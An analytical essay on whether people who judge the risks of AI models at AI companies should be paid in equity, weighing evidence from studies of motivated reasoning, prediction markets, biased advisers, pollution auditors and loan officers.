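A person who would face the truth among realists avoids it, given the same evidence, when her colleagues are in denial. This happens when their denial harms her, because their mistakes make the truth more frightening. When their denial helps her, it makes her more willing to face the truth. For example, bank staff who are too optimistic about safe mortgages in a mild recession still make money for the bank, which makes the bad news easier for a colleague to accept. Denial therefore spreads mainly in dangerous projects, which may include advanced AI.

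A judge paid in cash still works with colleagues who hold shares. Suppose cash pay means that success is worth only 8 units to the safety lead, while her colleagues keep their shares and carry on. She is still better off in denial, though only by 0.07 units. She would accept the news if her colleagues did, so their beliefs matter more here than the change in her pay. But if success were worth less than about 7.7 units to her, she would face the news at least some of the time.

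Bénabou also found that beliefs tend to spread downward from leaders. Workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's misplaced optimism, but their own does the manager little harm, so they have more reason to share the manager's denial than the manager has to share theirs. If this applies to AI companies, paying the safety lead in cash may do little to reduce her bias while the chief executive above her holds shares worth billions.

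This is a theory, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated beliefs across a whole firm or market. He relied on accident reports and case studies, along with signs that the optimism was sincere, such as mortgage bankers buying houses for themselves near the peak of the bubble.

Google has produced some of the best data on optimism inside a technology company. From 2005, its employees could bet on questions such as how many users Gmail would have or whether a product would launch on time. They bet with a play currency called Goobles, which bought raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that these markets overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by 10 percentage points. The bias was larger in questions with two possible answers, where the price of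 the good outcome implied a 46% chance but it happened only about 20% of the time.

Google employees who shared an office made the most similar bets. The similarity faded with distance along the same floor, and the bets of people on different floors were no more alike than those of people in different cities. Staff moved desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could check that the pattern wasn't just due to like-minded people sitting together. Bets can also become similar because neighbours share accurate information, so this is evidence that beliefs in general spread between colleagues, but not evidence that denial spreads.

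Google paid its employees partly in stock, so the study can't show that the optimism would have existed without equity. The optimistic bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose and on the days just after. Employees may have become more hopeful because their stock made them wealthier, or the rising price may have improved everyone's mood, including that of employees with little stock.

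Effort seems to have mattered too. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) later found in *Corporate Prediction Markets* that people who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success. They may have believed in it, or they may have wanted to impress management, since the prices appeared on the front page of the company's internal website. But not everyone tried to please management. A senior manager joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" when the markets correctly predicted that Google would keep failing to hire a certain executive.

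The bias had disappeared by the end of the study period, as experienced traders bet against it and unskilled traders dropped out. Employees presumably still owned stock by then, so equity does not make optimism permanent. But Google's traders learned every quarter whether they had been right, and people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe get no such feedback.

### Who joins

A group can be too optimistic because of who joined and who left (a selection effect), even if nobody in it has ever changed their mind.

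Suppose 1,000 qualified people read the same evidence about an AI project, and the evidence supports a 20% risk of serious harm. They make honest errors in both directions, and their average estimate is 20%. The company then offers each of them a job at the same salary, with no shares. People who think the project is safe are more willing to accept.

| Estimated risk | Candidates | Share who accept | New employees |
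|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| 10% | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| 20% | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| 30% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 35% | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The 290 people who join estimate the risk at 12.1% on average, so the staff underestimate it by almost eight percentage points before the company has paid anyone. If half of the employees who put the risk at 20% or more later resign in frustration, the average among the rest falls to 10.4%. Warning the staff about motivated reasoning would not help, because they formed their estimates before they had any reason to want a particular answer.

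The same thing may happen when people found companies. Cowgill and colleagues describe an "entrepreneur's curse", an idea from earlier economists that the people who start firms are those who most overrate their chances. Their own data partly fit this kind of selection. Newly hired Google employees were on the optimistic side of the markets, and longer-serving employees were better calibrated. But the new employees also had less practice at betting, which could also explain the difference.

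Selection at AI companies could work differently. A company that advertises its concern about safety may attract people who are more worried than average about AI in general. Carlsmith, for example, joined Anthropic despite his high estimate of the danger. These employees would still have to believe that working there does more good than harm, so the company might select for people who take the danger seriously but trust its own models too much. A survey of their views about AI in general would not detect this.

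### A stake that everyone shares

Nearly everyone would like to believe that AI will not kill them or their children, including outside evaluators who own no shares. One could argue that no judge is therefore truly disinterested, and that it is odd to worry about shares when every possible judge has a much bigger reason to ignore the risk.

Fear of bad news can make people avoid it. Bénabou cites research on people who refuse tests for HIV or for inherited cancer risks even where the tests are anonymous and everyone has health insurance. They may gain some peace of mind, but they lose the chance of earlier treatment.

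But equity can still make judgments worse when fear already biases every judge. If fear halves the odds that every judge gives, and owning shares reduces a shareholder's odds by a further 30%, a judge without shares is still closer to the truth. The wish to survive is also a reason to find out about a danger while there is time to prevent it. In Bénabou's model, people are more likely to face bad news when their own choices have more effect on the outcome. If half of the safety lead's gain or loss came from her own work, instead of a quarter, she would accept the bad news even among colleagues who denied it. Someone with real power to stop a release can do far more about AI risk by facing it than an ordinary citizen, who can do little about it, just as one person can do little about global warming.

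### How money could feed the other causes

People who favour cash pay can accept most of this argument and still expect cash to help, because equity may strengthen or start the other causes of optimism. Suppose the safety lead took her job mainly for the shares. After three years she has friends at the company, a reputation in the field and an identity built around the work. Selling her shares now would not undo any of that. But if the company had offered cash from the start, she might never have joined, or might have left after a year. An experiment that switched current employees to cash for six months would miss this effect.

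Money can also help denial spread. Bénabou found that people are more likely to deny bad news together when they have a larger stake in the group's success, and named company pension plans and performance bonuses among the causes. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held an average of 58% of their pension savings in company stock. Most never moved the money, although they could have at almost any time. If shares make a whole company more prone to denial, taking them away from one safety lead is a poor test of the remedy. Taking shares away from the leaders, whose beliefs spread most easily, might change the views of people whose own pay stayed the same.

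Equity can also add to the career pressure. Saunders reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose millions of dollars of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI could have dismissed a member of its safety advisory group who disagreed with the leadership, then used such an agreement to silence them. It has since taken steps to undo these agreements. The agreements affected what people could safely say, whatever they believed, and would have had much less force against someone who had already been paid in cash.

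Finally, equity may attract optimists. A share is worth more to someone who expects the company to succeed, so a company can hire optimists more cheaply by paying them in shares. Cowgill and Zitzewitz take this argument from earlier research on stock options. Suppose the company in the example above, which offered no shares, would get the same acceptances if it offered shares and lower salaries. Suppose also that a generous cash offer would appeal more evenly, so that 60%, 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the five groups accepted. With the cash offer, the company would hire 315 people with an average estimate of 15.2% instead of 12.1%. Cash would remove more than a third of the selection bias, even though no one's estimate had changed.

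That holds only if people who expect commercial success also expect safety, and they may not. Someone who thinks AI will soon be extremely powerful could reasonably believe both that the shares will rise sharply and that the danger is grave. Offering shares might therefore attract more staff who are worried about AI risk than paying cash would.

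## The case for letting risk judges hold equity

Someone can accept that shares bias a judge and still want the judge to keep them. An accurate warning achieves nothing if the company ignores it, and a judge who holds shares might find people there more willing to listen. Shares might also give judges a reason to use their power carefully, raise money for charity, and help the company recruit able judges.

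### A warning that costs money

In the 2024 discussion of Scholl's proposal, one participant described the strongest objection they knew of. If judges have as much to lose as other employees, a warning that could shut the company down is a costly signal, meaning something people would rarely do unless they were sincere. When the safety lead recommends a halt that would take $3.49 million off the value of her 120,000 owned and promised shares, her colleagues know she hasn't done it lightly.

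Suppose a company tests 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous. A judge paid in cash warns whenever she has serious doubts, while one who holds shares warns only when she is nearly sure.

| Judge's pay | Dangerous models she warns about | Safe models she warns about | Chance that a warning is right | Dangerous models she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 18 | 24 | 43% | 2 |
| Shares | 12 | 4 | 75% | 8 |

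If the executives halt a model only when it is more likely to be dangerous than safe, they will ignore every warning from the judge with cash pay and release all 20 dangerous models, but they will act on the shareholder's warnings and release only eight. If they are willing to halt a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, cash pay is much safer. The company then releases only two dangerous models, although it also halts 24 safe ones. Warnings that cost the judge money therefore help most when executives are reluctant to halt a model.

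Someone replied that a judge should estimate the risk, and the company should then take the action it had chosen in advance for that level of risk. The process is broken if the outcome depends on how much the warning cost the judge. The judge paid in cash could, for example, attach a probability to each warning so that executives could identify the strongest ones without anyone losing money. The first participant agreed, but did not expect AI companies to have a sound process and thought it would be hard to choose the right actions in advance.

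That participant still concluded, from what they knew of the companies, that risk judges should be paid in cash. They also noticed a weakness in the argument for equity. Incorruptible altruists could hold equity fairly safely, but a sacrifice is less impressive from someone who doesn't care about money. The signal is strongest from people who do care about money, and shares are most likely to bias those people's judgment.

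Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before any would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Senior colleagues largely agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as replying that Coxon was correct and that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

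So the people who mattered believed Coxon and carried on anyway. His lost shares may not have been why they believed him. His posts already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported the loss, and Hubinger seems to have held the same view before. Coxon was also a researcher who quit, not a risk judge using an official power to block a release.

A warning is more believable when the person giving it stands to lose money, but that potential loss can also make warnings rarer. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies that misreported their finances were more likely to avoid whistleblowers if they granted ordinary employees more stock options. The study covered 663 companies that faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011 (Fortune 2017). Options granted during the violation averaged 1.37% of the company's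 shares where an employee blew the whistle and 2.44% where nobody did (Posner 2016).

The companies chose how many options to grant, so other differences between them could explain the result. Sloan (2016), discussing the same research, called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out an argument for the opposite effect. Long-term shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud before it grows, so owning stock should make people more willing to report one. Even if Call and colleagues are right, their result concerns what employees report, and employees who keep quiet about a fraud may still know it is happening.

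### Standing among colleagues

The same participant in the 2024 discussion thought that colleagues would feel more loyal to judges treated as normal employees, and would more readily accept a decision from them that cost everyone money. Such judges might also be less likely to see themselves as part of a rival "AI safety" camp. Seeing themselves that way could bias them toward alarm.

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* suggested that holding shares might make a risk judge more persuasive to her colleagues. She could tell them that a halt would hurt their equity and hers, but that they had to do what was right. The reader thought the public would be more likely to trust a judge without shares, because outsiders struggle to tell what serves a company's interests and many already suspect that talk of extinction is good for business.

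OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 how much they depended on the staff. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) write that the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired its CEO, Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. The directors reversed their decision after 700 of the 770 employees, by Fried and Reiter's count, threatened to leave for Microsoft.

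Owning shares might not have saved the directors, though. The employees objected to losing Altman, and many of them had equity that the firing put at risk. The employees' pay may have mattered more than the directors' pay.

Loyalty can also make judges less objective. If denial spreads among colleagues, as in Bénabou's model, a judge who feels like one of the team may find it harder to resist. Judges also don't need shares to have standing, since NASA's adversarial software testers had it without owning any. A company can give its judges authority through its rules, however their colleagues feel about them.

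### Who would take the job

Risk judges who give up equity take an immediate pay cut unless they receive cash of equal value. One participant in 2024 put mid-level pay at the large AI companies at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Without the equity, someone on $850,000 would earn about $283,000. A pay cut of that size could drive away researchers who care about money as well as safety, and Carlsmith expected their number to grow as safety issues became more prominent.

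The people who took the job anyway might be less biased but also less skilled. To see how these compare, treat a judge's typical error as

√(bias² + scatter² ÷ *n*),

where scatter is the size of her random errors and *n* is the number of judges whose estimates the company averages. Suppose skilled judges with shares have a bias of 4 percentage points and a scatter of 5, while less skilled judges with cash have a bias of 1 and a scatter of 8. One skilled judge has a typical error of 6.4 points, compared with 8.1 for one of the others, so the company does better with the biased expert. But averaging cancels random errors and leaves a shared bias untouched. With nine judges, the typical error is 4.3 points for the skilled group and 2.8 for the less skilled one.

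The recruitment argument is therefore strongest where a decision depends on one or two experts. People who accept lower pay may worry more than average about AI, and their worry could offset the optimism of the rest of the company or lead them to overestimate the risk.

### Shares pledged to charity

A judge who gave up her shares would also give up the donations she could have made with them. Carlsmith hoped to give away some of his own equity. He guessed that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, should be glad that various Anthropic employees had accepted theirs, depending on how much those employees gave and to whom.

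A pledged share can still bias its holder if she cares enough about the charity. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who told Scholl that equity had little effect on their decisions, has made a legally binding pledge of half their shares. Thomas reports that Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter.

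Suppose the safety lead qualifies for the larger match, pledges 50,000 of the 100,000 shares she already owns, and the company matches them in shares. Charities will then receive 200,000 shares in total. If the price falls 30% from $97, she loses $1.46 million on the 50,000 shares she kept, instead of $2.91 million on all 100,000, but the charities lose $5.82 million. If she values a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents of her own, the pledge makes her care more about the share price.

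Thomas accepted that money pledged to charity still creates bias, but argued that Thomas's own shares add very little to it. Colleagues hold far larger sums that will probably go to similar causes, so even without shares, Thomas would have 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If so, paying risk judges in cash instead of equity would not remove this incentive, and outside evaluators funded by AI company employees may have it too.

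An altruist should also care far more about preventing a catastrophe than about funding charities, and so has good reason not to knowingly trade safety for donations. This protects less against bias when the evidence is ambiguous, and people may find it easier to excuse a hopeful reading when the money would go to a good cause.

Karnofsky's wife had pledged most of her Anthropic shares but none of her OpenAI shares. He said he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all. Outsiders can compare his public positions with that claim, but they have no way to know what he would have advocated if his family had owned no shares.

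The same problem can affect an institution. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company, and the foundation's directors decide which causes to fund. Fried and Reiter think this could make the directors less willing to sacrifice profit for safety, since lower profits would leave them less to give away.

### Judges who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter use "guardians" to mean people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission and who choose their own successors. A company can pay a sales manager according to sales, but it can't reward guardians for how well they benefit humanity, because it has no comparable measure of that benefit. If investors can't dismiss them either, guardians are accountable to nobody. Critics usually say guardians do too little, because founders, investors and employees with equity pressure them into giving way,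 but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much.

Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies set up an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. It then gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the board wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competitors after the directors failed to remove Altman.

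Two cases are not much evidence, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead concludes from the Ben & Jerry's case that the structure left the mission exposed to a parent company that nobody could restrain, which would mean the board had too little power.

Equity also might not solve the problem. Shares in Unilever would have given the board a reason to avoid a costly boycott, but only by making it care more about Unilever's profits. Shares may likewise make a risk judge less likely to block a safe model and more likely to approve a dangerous one. Some research links directors' shareholdings to more careful oversight. The Advisors' Blog's *Director Compensation* (2025) describes a study of more than 5,000 companies in which share prices were less likely to crash when directors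 owned more stock. But this is a correlation, and a crash harms shareholders, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

Fried and Reiter favour a different safeguard for investors, a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of them dismiss the guardians. Anthropic has one for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Thomas, in late 2025, before the company went public, using it required 85% of the voting stock or separate majorities of the founders and two groups of investors. The switch makes the trustees accountable to investors without giving them shares, but investors may want to release a model that the public would want to stop. A risk judge could instead answer to a body that checks the quality of her reasoning and the accuracy of her shorter-term forecasts.

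### Where the three positions disagree

Advocates of cash pay, sceptics who expect optimism to survive without equity, and defenders of equity disagree first about whether removing equity would remove judges' bias. Scholl's remedy would improve judges' beliefs only if it removed much of that bias. If a judge's identity and colleagues keep her optimistic, cash pay might make her reports and decisions more honest but would barely change her estimate of the risk. Defenders of equity can accept either answer, but the more bias cash pay removes, the greater the benefits of equity must be to justify keeping it.

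They also disagree about whether judges with no financial stake reach different verdicts. This is a separate question, because someone who has never had a stake may judge differently from an insider who has just sold her shares. If judges with and without a stake reach the same verdicts on the same evidence, excluding shareholders would mainly improve appearances. If their verdicts differ, someone still has to work out which group is closer to the truth, since judges without a stake may be careless, poorly informed or too alarmed.

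The remaining disagreement is about whether to change how risk judges are paid or to replace them. If bias fades once the payment stops, a company can keep its experienced insiders and rewrite their contracts. If bias persists in insiders but is weaker in people who never had a stake, the company would do better to give the decision to a newcomer, even though that person may know less about the model and have less influence over the people who built it.

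## Does the bias go when the payment goes?

Researchers would struggle to test whether safety staff become less biased once a payment stops. They have instead run experiments in which they varied when people learned about a payment, or offered one and then withdrew it. The results suggest that removing the money reduces the bias, but by less if people have already judged the evidence with the money in mind.

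### Learning about the money before or after the evidence

Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, asked people to act as advisers and recommend one of two investments to a client. The advisers earned a commission that depended on which investment they recommended. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards.

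All the advisers knew about the commission before they made their recommendation, so they all had the same reason to misreport their views. If the commission affected only what they told the client, it should have made no difference when they learned about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 advisers would recommend an investment that paid no commission. With a commission, 40 recommend it if they learn about the money after reaching a view, and 60 if they learn about it before. Then 10 advisers change their advice for the money even after reaching a view, and another 20 change it only if they know about the money while forming one.

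Another possible explanation for the result is that an adviser who has not yet reached a view finds it easier to say whatever pays, because she has no earlier verdict to overrule. Gneezy and colleagues favour self-deception as the explanation, since it lets advisers benefit themselves and still feel ethical. They also found limits to self-deception. Presumably people find it harder to deceive themselves when one option is plainly better, but the evidence about AI risk is often ambiguous.

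The safety lead knows what is in her contract before she sees any test results. If her shares affect how she reads those results, she would have to sell them before the tests began, not just before writing her report. A company could also try to put her in the position of the advisers who learned late, by mixing its own results with a rival's and hiding which model produced which. She would then not know which verdict would benefit her shares. But she would probably recognise a model she had worked on for two years.

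Linda Babcock and colleagues had already studied the effect of timing in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the experiment. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver after an accident. One person played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver. The driver started with $10 and lost $1 for every $10,000 in the settlement. If the pair could not agree within 30 minutes, they had to accept a judge's award of $30,560 and pay legal fees.

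Some pairs learned their sides before they read the testimony. Others read it first, predicted the judge's award, and learned their sides just before they negotiated. The pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. Babcock and her colleagues had expected this because they thought it was easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. In their experiments, people playing the motorcyclist typically predicted an award almost twice as large as people playing the driver did, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus.

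Bargainers were assigned a side to argue as well as given a financial incentive, so some of their bias may come from having a side, which biases debaters even without payment. The advisers in *Bribing the Self* had no side to argue, so that experiment is better evidence about the effect of money.

The bargaining result is also less secure than it once looked. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. Pairs who knew their sides first settled less often, as before, but the effect was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, mostly favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success. In their data, bargainers' tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole drop in settlements.

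The experiment that Spamann cited, in which people listed the weaknesses of their own case, used the same lawsuit and left their stakes unchanged. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the lawsuit to 98 business students, whose negotiation results counted towards a course grade. In 23 of the 49 pairs, both students wrote their lists before predicting the award.

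| | Ordinary pairs (26) | Pairs who listed their weaknesses (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

With so few pairs, the remaining gap could plausibly have been anything from zero to about $17,000, so the exercise may not have removed all the bias. It still helped more than a warning did. In earlier work, people who were told about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. An AI company could ask the safety lead to write down how her safeguards might fail before she estimates the risk. This would cost almost nothing, and the company could do it whether or not it changed her pay.

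### After the bonus ends

Suppose the safety lead sells her shares before the next round of tests. She spent years judging models while she owned the shares, and that experience might still affect her judgments.

Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, tested whether a payment still affects advisers after it ends. Each adviser recommended one of three risky options to a client, who, unlike the adviser, did not know the possible earnings or the probabilities. Option A was so risky that only people who like risk should have wanted it. One group of advisers could earn a small bonus by recommending option A, while a control group could not. Every adviser then chose an option for themselves and advised a second client, with no bonus for anyone.

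Chen and Gesche, in *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, summarise the results:

| Share choosing or recommending option A | Never offered a bonus | Offered a bonus at first |
|---|---|---|
| First client | almost nobody | more than half |
| Adviser's own choice, no bonus | slightly under 10% | almost three times as many |
| Second client, no bonus | almost nobody | 30% |

Removing the bonus reduced the bias. But if "more than half" means 55%, then more than half of the bonus's effect on advice remained when advisers met the second client. In the 2016 version of the paper, Chen and Gesche described the increase in the advisers' own choices as similar to the increase in their advice. In the abstract of the October 2017 revision, they instead reported that advisers who had been offered the bonus chose or recommended option A "up to six times more often" than the control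 group. In both versions, the effect outlasted the bonus.

The advisers' own choices are perhaps the most surprising result, because those who picked option A bore the risk themselves. They knew the odds, so the bonus can hardly have misled them about the facts. It seems to have changed which option they thought was best, or at least which one they were willing to pick. The safety lead could similarly estimate a model's risk correctly but have come to accept more risk than she would have without the shares.

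Chen and Gesche attribute the lasting effect to advisers' wish to seem incorruptible. An adviser who recommended option A for the bonus, then switched once the bonus was gone, would show that money had swayed her. To avoid this, she persuades herself that option A was a good choice all along. The 2016 version emphasises advisers' self-image, while Chen and Gesche (2017) write of a concern with "appearing incorruptible". If advisers mainly wanted to look consistent to the researchers, their private views may have changed less than their choices. Some may also have repeated their first answer just to save effort.

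If the explanation is right, a safety lead who approved three models while she owned shares has a reason to approve a similar fourth model after selling them, because rejecting it might suggest that the shares had influenced her before. But AI models change from one release to the next, so she could cite new test results to explain why she changed her mind. The advisers had no new evidence to cite, because their second client faced the same three options as the first. The lasting effect may therefore be weaker at an AI company than it was in the experiment. A company could weaken it further by giving former shareholders new questions and asking newcomers to review the questions the shareholders had already answered.

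Chen and Gesche suspect that people who have earned commissions for years will be slow to change after a ban, and they think the same could apply to experts who advise policymakers after working with the industries affected. That is plausible, but their experiment used a single small bonus. Years of payments might make a bias harder to shift, but the bias might also fade after years without them.

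### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Judges who knowingly write something false for money don't have to change their minds to report accurately, so their reports could improve as soon as the incentives change. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, is consistent with this.

Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to have environmental audits, and they chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. For two years, the researchers tried a new system at some of the plants, in which they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed amount from a central fund, and had others check their work. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and passed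 far fewer plants that should have failed. These plants then reduced their pollution.

Auditors who keep reporting readings just under the limit probably know the readings are wrong. So the reform may have changed what auditors reported without changing their beliefs. It was still worth doing, since the plants polluted less. More candid reports from people who judge AI risk could help in the same way.

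We can't tell which part of the reform worked, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. Random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, central pay stops it from rewarding one, and checks make a false report riskier for the auditor. The checks may have caused nearly all of the improvement, or they might have achieved little if plants could still have replaced a strict auditor. Testing every combination of the three changes would require eight groups of plants, including one that kept the old system.

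This matters for AI because paying risk judges in cash would copy only a small part of the reform.

| Change in Gujarat | Would paying an AI risk judge in cash do the same? |
|---|---|
| Auditors assigned at random | No. The company would still choose the judge and could replace her |
| Fixed pay from a central fund | Partly. Her pay would no longer follow the share price, but it would still come from the company |
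| Checks on the auditors' work | No. The company would need a separate system for this |

Fees were enough to make the old auditors lenient, with no need for shares in the plant. They depended on the plant's money and wanted it to hire them again. A safety lead with a cash salary would still depend on the company whose models she judged, and so would an outside evaluator who hoped for another contract.

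AI companies could copy more of the reform by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body choose evaluators at random and pay them. Checking the evaluators' work would be harder, because an inspector can remeasure a plant's emissions but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe. A second team could rerun some of the safety tests to catch false or careless results, but this would not catch a judge who reported the results accurately and drew too hopeful a conclusion from them.

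### Never owning shares, receiving no more, and giving them up

To take equity away from its risk judges, a company could hire judges who have never owned its shares, stop granting shares to its current judges, or have its current judges give up the shares they own. These changes would probably affect judgment differently.

If the company stopped granting the safety lead new shares, a 30% fall in the share price would still cost her $3.49 million, so her financial stake in her next verdict would be almost as large as before. If she exchanged all her shares for cash, a fall in the price would affect her no more than it would affect a newcomer who had never owned any. But unlike the newcomer, she would have spent years judging the company's models as a shareholder.

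In the earlier invented example, the evidence supported a 20% risk and money was one of five influences on the judge. Suppose that half of money's influence remains after she sells her equity, roughly as in Chen and Gesche's experiment. Money then multiplies the odds by about 0.84 instead of 0.7, since 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.7.

| What the company does | Factor for money | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps paying her in shares | 0.7 | 5.9% |
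| Stops new grants, but she keeps her shares | about 0.7 | about 5.9% |
| Has her give up all her shares | 0.84 | 7.0% |
| Hires someone who has never owned shares | 1 | 8.2% |

The last row assumes that the newcomer is subject to all the same influences except money, but she may not yet see herself as someone who builds AI responsibly. If that influence were missing too, she would put the risk at 11.3%. So if a company compared its newcomers with its long-serving shareholders, it could easily blame the shares for a difference that came partly from how people see themselves.

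Timing also matters for people who, like Carlsmith, accept equity and think they may sell it later. If they are like the advisers in Chen and Gesche's experiment, selling would undo only part of the effect of owning the shares. It would be safer to refuse the shares before judging anything, at least for someone whose main job is to assess risk.

Stopping new grants would do more over time. Existing staff would gradually sell their shares or leave, and their replacements would never have owned any. That could take years. In the meantime, the company could announce that it no longer paid its risk judges in equity, even though most of them were still shareholders.

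### Students, small stakes and real fortunes

Most of this evidence comes from people who had little experience with the task and little to gain. The person playing the driver in the lawsuit had $10 at stake, while the safety lead could lose $3.49 million.

Experience may not protect people who judge AI risk from bias. Babcock and colleagues cited studies in which doctors and professional negotiators made different decisions when researchers described the same situation in different words. They also cited signs of self-serving bias among experienced trial lawyers and people who negotiate teachers' contracts. They argued that lawyers could learn about their bias only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than they expected, and that even then many would blame the judges. People who judge AI risk get even less feedback than trial lawyers do.

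In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professional advisers and ordinary people how much of an imaginary investor's money to put into risky assets. The professionals took more account of the investor's circumstances, but they were also more influenced by their own income and dislike of risk. So experts can be better at a task and still let their own situation affect the answer. However, the study examined advisers' personal circumstances, not what happens when a commission ends.

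The effect of larger stakes is harder to predict. A person with millions of dollars at risk has a much stronger reason to want a reassuring answer. She also has far more reason to be careful, because approving a dangerous AI model could do great harm, while a bad recommendation in the laboratory costs a client very little. The bias also can't keep growing in proportion to the money. A small bonus led more than half of Chen and Gesche's advisers to recommend option A, so even a bonus a thousand times larger could not have doubled that share.

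Laboratory findings about self-serving beliefs do not always replicate. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated a well-known 2015 experiment with a larger sample and some changes to the design, and did not find the original result. If anything, people's beliefs leaned the other way. This doesn't refute the studies of advisers, which used different tasks, but it is a reason to trust the direction of their results more than the exact percentages. A company could learn little from students who had just lost a small bonus about how much bias would remain in someone who had just sold $11.64 million of shares.

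## Do bankers and financial advisers without a stake judge differently?

Banks employ people to judge risk, and researchers can check later which borrowers repaid. Studies of bankers and financial advisers can test experienced professionals, and some also record what those professionals did with their own money. Pay clearly affects which loans bankers approve, but it is less clear that it affects how risky they think the loans are. Many people in finance have sincerely believed in the bad investments they were paid to sell. None of these studies compares judges who own shares in their employer with judges who don't, so the evidence about equity is indirect.

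### Loan officers paid to approve

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, recruited about 200 loan officers from Indian banks, who typically had ten years of experience. The officers judged real applications for small business loans that a bank had already processed, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out. Each session included four loans that the borrowers had repaid, one that had gone bad and one application that the bank had rejected, but the officers did not know this mix.

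The researchers randomly assigned a pay contract for each session. The main three paid these amounts per application, in rupees:

| Contract | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Twenty rupees was about 40 US cents, and the typical officer earned $2.50 an hour. If *p* is the chance of default, an officer who cared only about money would approve a loan under the baseline contract when

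20 × (1 − *p*) > 10,

or whenever the risk was below 50%. Under the penalty contract, she would approve when 50 × (1 − *p*) > 100 × *p*, or below 33%. Under the volume contract, she would approve everything without reading it.

Volume pay raised approvals by about 8 percentage points compared with the baseline, but the officers still declined about one application in six and gave up 20 rupees each time. Cole and colleagues think the officers also cared about their reputations or careers.

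| Contract | Repaid loans that officers approved | Defaulted loans that officers approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78% | 72% | 6 points |
| Penalty | 75% | 61% | 14 points |
| Volume | 87% | 81% | 6 points |

Officers on volume pay were more lenient toward both good and bad loans. They told the two apart about as well as they did under the baseline contract, which was not very well. This looks more like a lower standard for approval than a worse understanding of the borrowers.

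The officers also scored each applicant's creditworthiness from 0 to 100. Their pay did not depend on the score, and the researchers told them the staff running the sessions would never review it, so the score is a better guide to what they believed. Officers on volume pay gave scores about 0.15 standard deviations higher, or a little over two points. Cole and colleagues conclude that pay distorts how even experienced professionals see risk.

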